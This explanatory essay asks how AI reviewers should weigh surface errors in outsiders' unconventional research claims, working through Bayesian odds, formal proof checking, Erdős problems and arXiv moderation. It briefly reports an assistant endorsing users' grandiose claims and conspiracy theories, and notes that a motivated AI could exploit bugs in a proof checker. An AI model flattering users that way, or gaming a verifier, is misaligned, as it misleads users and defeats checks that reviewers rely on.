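# Should AI reviewers discount unconventional claims for superficial errors?

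## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In peer review, specialists judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Language models now do part of this work. An *AI reviewer* is a language model, or a system built on one, that judges research for a journal, a conference or a user who asks. Some of this research comes from *outsiders*, authors without the training, position or publication record usual in the field. Some of it makes an *unconventional claim*, one that conflicts with what most specialists accept or uses methods they do not recognise. Such work often contains spelling mistakes, odd notation, wrong citations and numerical errors. Most unconventional claims are wrong but a few are right, so the AI reviewer has to decide what each mistake shows about the claim.

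Suppose a retired plumber writes a twelve-page paper arguing that a certain water-softening additive, which corrosion specialists regard as harmless to copper, makes copper pipes leak years early. He has visited homes with and without the additive and counted the leaks. His manuscript spells "corrosion" with one r throughout, cites a metallurgy paper under the wrong year, and gives the number of homes as 84 in the abstract but 48 in the table of results. He gives it to an AI reviewer and asks whether he is right.

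The AI reviewer can fail by dismissing a correct claim or by endorsing a wrong one, and the two errors harm different people. If the additive does ruin pipes, a dismissal denies the plumber credit, but it mostly harms householders who will never learn that a review took place. That makes wrongful dismissals hard to count. A wrong endorsement in a journal harms readers who build on the result or rip out sound plumbing. In a private conversation, it first harms the plumber, who loses months of work and perhaps savings, and then wastes the time of the specialists he asks to read his manuscript.

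*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the private case. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In some conversations the assistant confirmed grandiose claims about the user's identity, and some users acted on conspiracy theories that it had endorsed. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so a company will not see the harm in its approval ratings.

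### Surface, repairable and critical errors

How much each of the plumber's mistakes matters depends on how it affects his conclusion. A *surface error* is a mistake in wording, layout, notation, citation or copying, such as the missing r, that the author can correct without changing the argument or the evidence. A *repairable error* is a real flaw in the argument or evidence that the author can fix without giving up the conclusion. For example, a proof about all whole numbers might overlook zero but need only two more lines to cover it. A *critical error* leaves the conclusion without support, and no available repair can fix it. For example, a study might find one town warmer than another only because a thermometer read two degrees high.

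Repairable errors are common in professional work. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered its authors Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gives AI feedback on papers before they are submitted. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35.4% of the responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Authors who liked the tool may have answered more readily. Even so, a real flaw in a draft does not show that its author is an amateur.

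Nobody can tell which of these kinds an error is just by looking at it. The mismatch between 84 and 48 homes could be a surface, repairable or critical error, and the manuscript would look the same in each case. If the plumber visited 48 homes, calculated everything from 48 and swapped two digits when he typed the abstract, it is a surface error. If he visited 84, got a usable inspection in 48 and then divided his leak counts by 84, his percentages are wrong, but the error is repairable if the gap between the two groups of homes remains after the correct division. If he left out 36 homes because they had the additive and their pipes were sound, the gap disappears when they are included, and the error is critical. To tell the cases apart, the AI reviewer has to redo the division, ask for the list of homes, or ask the plumber what happened to the other 36.

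Citations raise the same difficulty. Language models often invent references, and in 2026 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, ran an automated search for references to papers that do not exist. According to ICLR's retrospective on that year's reviewing, the search also flagged real papers whose foreign-language titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people checked each flagged submission. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference on grounds of conduct, whether or not the paper's conclusion depended on that reference.

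### Starting odds and the likelihood ratio

A claim also has *starting odds*, meaning how likely a claim of its kind is to be right before anyone examines its contents. The odds are poor for discoveries that people believe they have made in conversation with a chatbot. According to *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, an essay addressed to such people, far more of them are mistaken than have a real breakthrough.

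The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is how much more often the sign appears in work that is right than in work that is wrong. A ratio above 1 counts in the claim's favour and a ratio below 1 counts against it. At exactly 1 the sign is worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, joins the two quantities:

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with R for "the claim is right", W for "the claim is wrong" and S for the sign:

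P(R | S) / P(W | S) = [P(R) / P(W)] × [P(S | R) / P(S | W)]

Here P(S | R) is the probability of seeing the sign in a claim that is right, and the other terms are defined the same way.

A made-up example shows why the rule holds. Suppose outsiders have written 10,000 manuscripts, of which 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Repeated misspellings appear in 30% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or one half. Among the misspelled manuscripts, 30 are right and 5,940 are wrong, so the odds are 1 to 198, half the starting odds. The chance that such a manuscript is right has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%.

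The misspellings halved the odds but hardly changed the verdict, because the claim was very probably wrong already. If the odds had been even, the same misspellings would have cut the chance that the claim was right from 50% to 33%, and an editor might well care about that. A reviewer counts one fact twice by setting low starting odds because the author is an outsider and then marking the claim down again because misspellings are typical of outsiders. The ratio for each further sign therefore has to come from comparing manuscripts that already share the earlier signs.

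### How peer review works and where AI reviewers stand in it

A journal editor first decides whether a manuscript deserves review. Editors reject many manuscripts at this stage, which is called desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to a few specialists, the referees, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The author responds to the reports, the referees may review the manuscript again, and the editor decides whether to publish it.

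Large computer science conferences follow much the same process on a fixed schedule, and their referees, called reviewers, also give each paper a numerical score. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked at ICML 2026. Reviewers advised area chairs, who ran the discussion of each paper, wrote a summary review and made a recommendation. The program chairs then made the final decisions with help from senior area chairs. That year, 17,886 reviewers handled 24,661 submissions, and the conference accepted 26.6%.

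Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that most reviewers are unpaid and many are graduate students or junior academics. Verma cites AAAI, a general AI conference, where submissions roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000. Conferences have started using AI officially. AAAI-26 added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, ran a trial in 2026 that randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, consult a language model freely, or consult one with structured guidance. For its 2027 meeting, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI help if reviewers disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves.

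Unofficial use is larger. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined all 75,800 reviews of the papers under review at ICLR 2026. A detector sold by the company Pangram had labelled 15,899 of them (21%) as AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector, when run on reviews from 2022 as a control, never confused fully human text with fully AI-generated text. It detected some AI involvement in more than half of the 2026 reviews.

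That control does not cover reviewers who form their own opinion and have a model reword it. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often misclassified polished human reviews as machine-written. The 21% is therefore a better estimate of how many reviews a model worded than of how many verdicts it decided. Scores rose with the amount of AI in a review, so Emi suspects that reviewers also let models make the judgement. Another possible explanation is that lenient or hurried reviewers use AI more.

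Bans have not stopped reviewers from using language models. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey after ICML 2026, 22.5% of respondents who had reviewed under a no-AI rule said they had used one anyway. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference had already rejected 497 papers by authors who broke its AI rules while serving as reviewers.

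Researchers disagree about whether the change is for the worse. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of 124 papers with reviews by well-paid experts. Both another AI model and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington also list resistance to unorthodox findings as a known fault of human reviewers. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth, and notes that authors at AAAI-26 ranked nitpicking among the AI reviews' three main weaknesses. The papers in King and Worthington's study came from university faculty, so the result doesn't show how an AI reviewer would treat a poorly spelled paper by someone outside that group.

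When the plumber pastes his manuscript into a chat window, the AI reviewer acts as desk editor, referee and final judge, and no one compares its opinion with those of two other referees. Some users then take the result to specialists. In *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) addresses readers who had seen a post about AI working on a publishable physics problem and wanted to share something even more impressive of their own.

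### Two answers

One view is that the plumber's surface errors are useful evidence of carelessness, and that a reviewer short of time should use it. Someone who leaves both 84 and 48 in the same manuscript probably hasn't reread it, and may not have recounted the leaks either. A reviewer can notice the slip in seconds, whereas verifying the leak counts would take weeks that could be spent on other people's work. Specialists already sort their reading in a similar way. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, count knowing what not to read among a scientist's important skills. They argue that it comes from long face-to-face contact within a specialty and lets scientists turn away fringe work without much agonising.

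That skill does little to justify a penalty for spelling, however. Collins and colleagues took their fringe papers from viXra, a repository for alternative views, and they describe its contributors as usually qualified scientists who can write in the standard style, so typos are not what distinguishes these papers. A misspelling can also come from dyslexia, a second language or the lack of a colleague to proofread, and none of these affects how a man counts leaks. An AI reviewer can read twelve pages in moments, so lack of reading time is a weaker excuse for it than for a person, although it still cannot inspect the pipes.

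The rival answer is that surface errors should carry no weight once someone can check the argument itself. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) is a good example. Abramov, a self-described "math noob", spent a month of free time directing AI models to produce a proof of a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. The conjecture concerns the omnific integers, the whole numbers of a system that also contains infinitely large quantities. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and it passed the mechanical checks of an online registry called Palomar. People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched Conway's conjecture, and a few who knew both Lean and the field thought it did. Neither check depends on Abramov's training or on whether the notes are free of typos.

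On this view, a reviewer's verdict should also stay the same after any *content-preserving edit*, a change to a paper's wording or layout that leaves its methods, results and claims unchanged. AI reviewers may not meet that standard, since Baumann and colleagues got them to give higher scores with a single automated rewrite that mostly changed style.

However, few claims come in a form that a computer can verify. The plumber counted the leaks himself, so a reviewer can redo all his arithmetic but still has to take his word for the count. The reviewer has to judge that count mostly by signs of care, and the muddled number of homes is far more relevant than the missing r.

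Bayes' rule helps locate the disagreement by showing that misspellings matter less as the check on a claim gets stronger. Suppose the odds that a claim is right again start at 1 to 99, and misspellings halve them. If the claim then passes a check that right claims pass thirty times as often as wrong ones, its chance of being right is about 13% with the misspellings and 23% without them. If right claims pass ten thousand times as often, as they might when the check is a computer-verified proof, the figures are 98% and 99%. For the plumber, a strong check would be an inspection of the same homes by someone else.

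## Setting the starting odds and deciding how much checking a claim deserves

An AI reviewer sets the starting odds by placing a claim in a *comparison class*, a group of similar earlier claims whose outcome is known, and asking what share of them were right. The choice of class can change the odds more than anything in the manuscript. If the class is everyone who has disputed a specialist consensus, it includes people who claimed to have invented perpetual-motion machines, and the plumber's odds are terrible. If the class is tradesmen who reported that a product was damaging the things they repair, his odds are probably much better, because tradesmen see many failures and their claims break no law of physics.

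A good class matches the claim in field, boldness and ease of checking. Field matters because specialists have searched some fields more thoroughly than others. Boldness is the amount of accepted knowledge that would have to be wrong. The plumber's claim requires specialists to have missed one reaction between an additive and a metal, whereas a manuscript that denies relativity requires a century of measurements to be wrong. Ease of checking matters because authors and their friends tend to weed out wrong claims that anyone can test in an afternoon. A theory that predicts nothing measurable has not been filtered in this way.

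A narrow reference class fits the claim better but contains fewer cases. A reviewer won't find fifty earlier manuscripts about copper by retired plumbers, for example. The reviewer has to widen the class until it holds enough settled cases to estimate the odds, starting by dropping the features least likely to affect the outcome.

### Counts from the Erdős problems

Some of the clearest counts come from mathematics, where a proof can settle a question. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how the site became a testing ground for language models.

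In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 that the team settled, five with apparently new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine existing ones. On either count, the model found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems. A second DeepMind team reported in May that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each.

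Harder problems give lower success rates for the same effort. The mathematician Terence Tao warns that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of those solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to known techniques, though it names three clear exceptions. It selected the open problems that looked hardest and most interesting, and tested five AI systems on them with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

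All these figures are success rates per problem attempted, but a reviewer needs the rate per claim submitted. If an amateur tries 700 problems and posts only the five proofs that survive checking, all of the submitted claims are correct even though under 1% of the attempts succeeded. People also announce successes more often than failures, so published solutions are what *FrontierMath Erdős* calls "a numerator without a denominator".

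One large release does provide an error rate per claim. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use the Lean proof language, reports that OpenAI had retracted three of them by mid-November because of a sign error. That is 0.4%, a minimum because errors may remain in papers that nobody has examined closely. The figure also comes from a leading laboratory, so it may not apply to claims from other sources.

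None of these figures counts how often outsiders' claims hold up. The 1 to 99 odds used for the plumber are an assumption, and an AI reviewer in the same position should call its starting odds a guess and check whether a different guess would change its decision. Even a real count can go out of date quickly. According to Quanta Magazine, the first historically significant proof by an AI model came in May 2026, so a count of AI proofs made a year earlier would have included no such success. Six months after that first proof, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

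### Amateurs who used AI

Liam Price, who left college after studying some mathematics, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, began giving Erdős problems to language models in late 2025. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a solution to problem 333, which they believed was the first solution of an open Erdős problem by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had made this mistake twice. By 4 January they had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

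Price's best-known result came in April 2026, when a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof for problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had tried and failed to prove the conjecture, calls the raw output "quite poor" and says an expert had to work out what it meant. But it contained a formula that was well known in neighbouring areas and that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof. heise's *Creative solution* reports that Bloom's site now marks the problem as solved and that the proof has passed a check in Lean. A reviewer who judged the raw text by its presentation would have marked down a correct proof.

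Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most new results on his site came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. He also told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to verify AI output now post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked and that no human will read.

Price says he doesn't have that background either. He gives each solution to a fresh chatbot, asks it to find faults, and repeats this until the solution looks workable. Barreto then helps him find mathematicians willing to check it. "Amateur with a chatbot" is therefore too broad a comparison class. The reviewer should ask what checks the claim has already passed, and whether anyone other than the author and the author's chatbot did them.

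### Credentials and the argument itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, argues in the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* that credentials lose nearly all their value once a competent reader has examined the argument. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If they offer no reasons, a listener should trust the geologist far more. But if both give equally good technical arguments, and the listener understands them and confirms the references, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

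Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to produce expert belief. Expert belief is evidence of truth only because it suggests that good arguments exist. A reader who already has the arguments learns nothing more from the belief:

P(truth | argument, expert belief) = P(truth | argument)

He compares this to a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. The pavement is more likely to be slippery at night, but someone who can see that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from knowing that it is night. Similarly, the likelihood ratio for credentials becomes 1 once the reader has fully checked the argument.

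A discussion on Bloom's site followed this pattern. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and never finished his master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but after a rapid exchange van Doorn convinced him that the argument was sound. Tao could settle the matter without knowing where van Doorn worked because he could read the whole argument.

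Yudkowsky accepts that we still rely on authority to some extent. An expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging an inference sometimes takes intuition that comes only from long experience.

The limit is much tighter for the plumber, whose argument rests on leaks that only he counted. A reviewer cannot tell from the page whether he invented some leaks, missed others, or left out a second set of homes he visited because they didn't fit. Reading his table can even make information about him more valuable. If it shows twice as many leaks in homes with the additive, the additive could have caused the gap, but so could selective counting. Evidence that he counts carefully and reports everything makes selective counting a less likely explanation, and so makes the additive a more likely one.

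A university post is only weak evidence of that kind of care. Dated photographs, a second person's count, or proof that he listed the homes before looking at any pipes would be much better. Credentials also failed as a safeguard when *Physics Letters B* published a paper by the physicist Steve Hsu that drew on original work by GPT-5. Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, examined the paper and concluded that the model had contributed incorrect ideas. Woit calls the paper nonsense in his post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, though one commenter thought that too harsh. Oppenheim warns that more such papers will pass peer review because they look technically correct.

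### What a formal proof checker settles

An author who writes a proof in Lean, as Abramov did for Conway's conjecture, must also write the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the software turns the proof into a complete record of its logical steps, and a small trusted program called the kernel verifies it. A separate program on another machine can check the record again, and spelling and credentials don't affect the result.

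The same process can expose faults in the paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes AI agents that translated published proofs into Lean. In one paper on an Erdős problem, the agents found that the proof of one case relied on a bound that could fail under that case's conditions. They still proved all four of their target theorems, so the error was repairable.

As with Conway's conjecture, people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem (no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more). A natural way to write this in Lean uses a number type that includes zero, which makes the formal statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes a theorem easier than intended is more dangerous, because a proof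 of the wrong statement can then pass.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems written in Lean, calls such a mismatch a *misformalization*. It separates mistakes made in translating a clear statement from those that arise because the original wording was incomplete or wasn't what its author meant. The wording of Problem 728 caused trouble, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). The website's version was vague and Erdős's intended meaning was unclear when Barreto announced the proof, which an AI system called Aristotle had produced in Lean. People therefore had to settle what the problem meant before they could agree that the proof solved it.

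Sometimes the formal theorem is not the paper's main theorem. Xena reports that of the 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a hurried reviewer could easily assume so. An AI reviewer should therefore read the formal statement and its definitions before giving the paper any credit for the check. That can be a lot of work. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

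The kernel can contain bugs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. He adds that, as of 20 November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows how a reader can guard against these problems. He explained what the formal theorems mean and why they match the conjecture, compiled all 175,187 files, and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then rechecked the proof with Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel. The proof passed all the machine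 checks.

Lean doesn't judge whether a result is new, so it could not have caught the mistake over problem 333.

### When a full check is worth its cost

For a claim without a formal proof, someone has to decide how much effort to spend on checking. Let p be the probability that the claim is right, V the value of finding out if it is, and C the cost of a full check. The reviewer should check fully when

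p × V > C

The rule assumes that everyone will ignore the claim if it isn't checked, and that a full check always shows when a claim is right. The case against checking should include the value of whatever the checker would otherwise have done with the time.

Suppose a referee needs ten hours at $100 an hour, so C is $1,000, and an AI check costs $5. These prices are illustrative, as are the other figures in this example. Dividing the cost by the probability gives the smallest value at which a check pays:

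| Chance that the claim is right | Referee ($1,000) | AI check ($5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $500 |
| 1 in 199 (the same claim with repeated misspellings) | $199,000 | $995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000,000 | $50,000 |

If the plumber is right, his town might save $150,000 in repairs. At a chance of 1 in 100, the expected benefit of checking is $1,500, which is enough to justify paying a referee. If the misspellings really do halve the odds, the expected benefit falls to about $754, which is not enough, so a referee can sensibly put the manuscript aside because of its spelling. The AI check costs $5, so it is worth running in both cases, and would be even if the chance were 1 in 10,000. An AI reviewer therefore has no reason to skip the check because of the spelling or a bad guess at the starting odds.

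The AI check is cheaper than a referee but less accurate. Suppose it passes 80% of right claims and 8% of wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 manuscripts are right, it would pass 80 right ones and 792 wrong ones. Checking them all by AI and sending the 872 that pass to referees would cost $922,000, or about $11,500 for each right claim found. Sending all 10,000 straight to referees would cost $10 million, or $100,000 for each. But the AI check would reject 20 right claims before any referee saw them. If it also penalises bad spelling, a disproportionate share of those 20 will come from people who spell badly.

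A check can also be valuable when the claim is wrong. If the plumber is about to spend $2,000 on leaflets warning his neighbours, finding a critical error first could save him the money. With a 99% chance that he is wrong, the expected saving alone is $1,980, provided he accepts the finding.

Checking a bold claim can take far more than ten hours. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, says that the mathematician Brian Conrad had spent months on a proposed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, and that it was looking good so far. Machine checks can be slow too. The agents in *LeanMarathon* took about eleven and a half hours to put the proof of problem 1196 into Lean, even with many of them working in parallel. For a famous conjecture, a small chance of success can still justify this much work because V is so large.

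### Limits on submissions

The time needed to check papers becomes a practical problem at arXiv, a free repository where researchers post papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators don't referee papers, but they reject those that fall below basic scholarly standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Spending ten hours refereeing each of that month's submissions would take more than 2,500 people working full time.

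Over the past year arXiv has tightened its rules several times. It first restricted review articles and opinion pieces in computer science. 404 Media reports that language models had made these fast and easy to write. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an academic email address was enough, according to Gault (2026). Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones (2026) that the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

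In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The evidence it accepts includes invented references and leftover notes from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real experimental numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Since October, an author may submit only two papers a month and have only three active at once. October still set a record, with 42,152 submissions (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

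Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors send in many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. A cap is aimed at those authors and would not affect the plumber, who has written only one paper.

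The endorsement rule is a much greater obstacle for him. To post his paper on arXiv, he would have to find an established author willing to vouch for him, and that person would at first have little to judge by except an unknown name and a misspelled manuscript.

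## How much a surface error should lower confidence

A typo may justify marking a claim down because someone careless with spelling may also be careless with measurements, which the reader can't see. Michael J. I. Brown of Monash University argues that good science takes months or years, so a meticulous scientist has time to proofread, and poor grammar can be a warning sign. His example is a preprint by Ermanno Borra and Eric Trottier, who claimed to have detected signals that were probably from extraterrestrial intelligence. Blurry graphs and stray captions made him wary. When he read on, he found a better reason to doubt the result: it relied on a mathematical method notorious for picking up artefacts.

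The argument is stronger when the small mistake is one of arithmetic. *Discrepancies in autologous bone marrow stem cell trials* (Nowbar, Mielewczik and colleagues, 2014) examined 49 trials that treated heart patients with stem cells from their own bone marrow. Eleven of the trials reported a standard deviation for a simple score of heart-failure symptoms, and in five the figure was mathematically impossible. Nowbar and colleagues worry that teams who get an easy calculation wrong may also have got harder ones wrong. Readers can't redo those without the patients' data.

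### Evidence from published papers

Nowbar and colleagues also counted *discrepancies*, meaning reported facts that cannot all be true, and found 604 across the 49 trials. Trials with more discrepancies tended to report a larger rise in ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out at each beat. The rank correlation was 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average change was 7.7 percentage points in the five trials with more than 30 discrepancies and −0.4 in the five with none. If the trials with no discrepancies are right, the treatment does not raise ejection fraction, and the main result of the trials with the most discrepancies is wrong.

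Five trials is a small group, however, and the people counting the discrepancies knew what each trial had reported. Some trials also produced more reports than others, so they had more chances to contradict themselves. The discrepancies may also have causes other than carelessness. According to *A Bias‐Corrected Bayesian Nonparametric Model for Combining Studies With Varying Quality*, further investigation found evidence of scientific misconduct in this field, and people who invent data can easily produce numbers that contradict each other.

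*Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 retracted trial reports with the unretracted trial report published just before each one in the same journal. Three scientists read all 100 without knowing which had been retracted, typically spending 23 minutes on each. A discrepancy counted only if all three and a senior colleague agreed on it. They found at least one in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others.

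Cole and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of 5.7, which overstates how much a discrepancy should lower a reviewer's confidence. The odds ratio compares papers that have a discrepancy with papers that don't, but a reviewer judging a single paper needs the likelihood ratio for what that paper contains. This is about 0.57 (0.48 divided by 0.84) for a paper with a discrepancy and about 3.3 (0.52 divided by 0.16) for a paper without one. A clean paper therefore raised the odds of soundness by more than a discrepancy lowered them.

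Retraction is only a rough measure of whether a report is wrong. Journals had retracted 23 of the 50 reports for misconduct, seven for plagiarism and only nine for errors. A plagiarised result may still be correct, and some of the unretracted reports may be wrong, so the true ratio could be higher or lower than 0.57.

Psychology offers much larger samples. Papers there usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (a number that depends mainly on the sample size) and a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. A program called statcheck can recalculate the p-value from the other two numbers. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values. Half of the papers that used such tests had at least one p-value that didn't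 match the other two numbers. In one paper in eight, the mismatch was large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. Errors this common can identify bad papers only if bad papers have many more of them, and we can't learn whether they do from how often the errors occur overall.

Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data*, came closer to testing the link. They studied 49 papers whose authors had been asked for their raw data. The 28 papers whose authors shared nothing contained 36 of the sample's 49 misreported p-values. Those 28 papers also had weaker evidence, with an average p-value of 0.0124 against 0.0079 in the other papers, a difference of 0.72 standard deviations. Errors and weak evidence were therefore each associated with withheld data, but when Wicherts and colleagues took data sharing into account, a paper's average p-value did not reliably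 predict its number of errors.

Even the connection between errors and withheld data may not hold. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues repeated the analysis on a larger set of papers and found no robust evidence for it (*Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, 2023). They also describe three large studies from 2017 that found no convincing link between errors and data availability.

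The direction of an error may be more informative than its presence, because carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. In 47 of the 49 errors that Wicherts and colleagues found, the reported p-value was too small, which made the result look stronger. Part of this imbalance comes from the way psychologists report p-values, since writing "below 0.05" for a p-value of 0.002 is vague but not wrong. But Nuijten and colleagues found that serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant, which could be a sign of bias. The plumber's missing r in "corrosion" doesn't help his case, but his abstract reports 84 homes where his table has 48. That error is worth asking him about because it makes his study look bigger.

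None of these studies measured how well misspellings predict unreliable work. Nowbar and colleagues deliberately left spelling and grammar out of their count, and the others counted contradictions, faulty sums or wrong p-values. Their results are relevant to the plumber's two conflicting figures for the number of homes. Cole and colleagues found contradictions between statements, such as an abstract that disagrees with the results, significantly more often in retracted reports.

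### From professionals to outsiders

All of this evidence comes from professionals, who have help in finding their mistakes. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, Aaronson recalls four substantive mathematical errors in his own published work that his students and colleagues pointed out to him. None affected the main message of the paper it appeared in. The plumber has no such help. An error in a professional's published paper suggests that several people were inattentive, since it has usually got past co-authors, referees and an editor. The same error in the plumber's manuscript is weaker evidence about his work, because it shows only that one man missed it.

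Untidiness and error might also be more strongly correlated in unsolicited manuscripts than in published papers. Editors probably accept a messy paper only if they see some merit in it, which keeps messy papers without merit out of journals.

If the plumber's starting odds already reflect that he is an outsider, the relevant comparison is between outsiders' right and wrong manuscripts. Suppose that 80% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones are untidy. The likelihood ratio is then 0.89, so untidiness should barely lower his odds. The studies of professionals make it reasonable to guess that the ratio for outsiders is below 1, but they don't show how far below.

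### The checklists experts use

Specialists who receive many amateur manuscripts have written down the signs they look for. Aaronson wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* because he wanted a way to decide in ten minutes or less whether a supposed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. He had just declined to read a preprint on a well-known problem about comparing networks, and its author later withdrew the claim. *The Crackpot Index*, a partly joking list by the mathematical physicist John Baez, gives points for the habits of people who believe they have revolutionised physics. Both lists mix signs about form with signs about content, and many of Baez's signs concern the author's attitude.

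| | Aaronson | Baez |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Not written in TeX, the typesetting program mathematicians use | A word in capitals (5 points); "Einstien" (5 points) |
| Content | Misunderstands the question; contradicts a known impossibility result; uses methods too weak for the problem | A logically inconsistent statement (3 points); no testable predictions (50 points) |
| Attitude | Dwells on "deep philosophical implications" | Suggests that he deserves a Nobel prize (20 points); compares himself to Galileo (40 points) |

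Aaronson says that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. The test's value also depends on how many correct breakthroughs fail it, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio. He names David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, among the exceptions. A commenter added the topologist Cliff Taubes, and Thomas Royen's correct proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality would also have failed the test.

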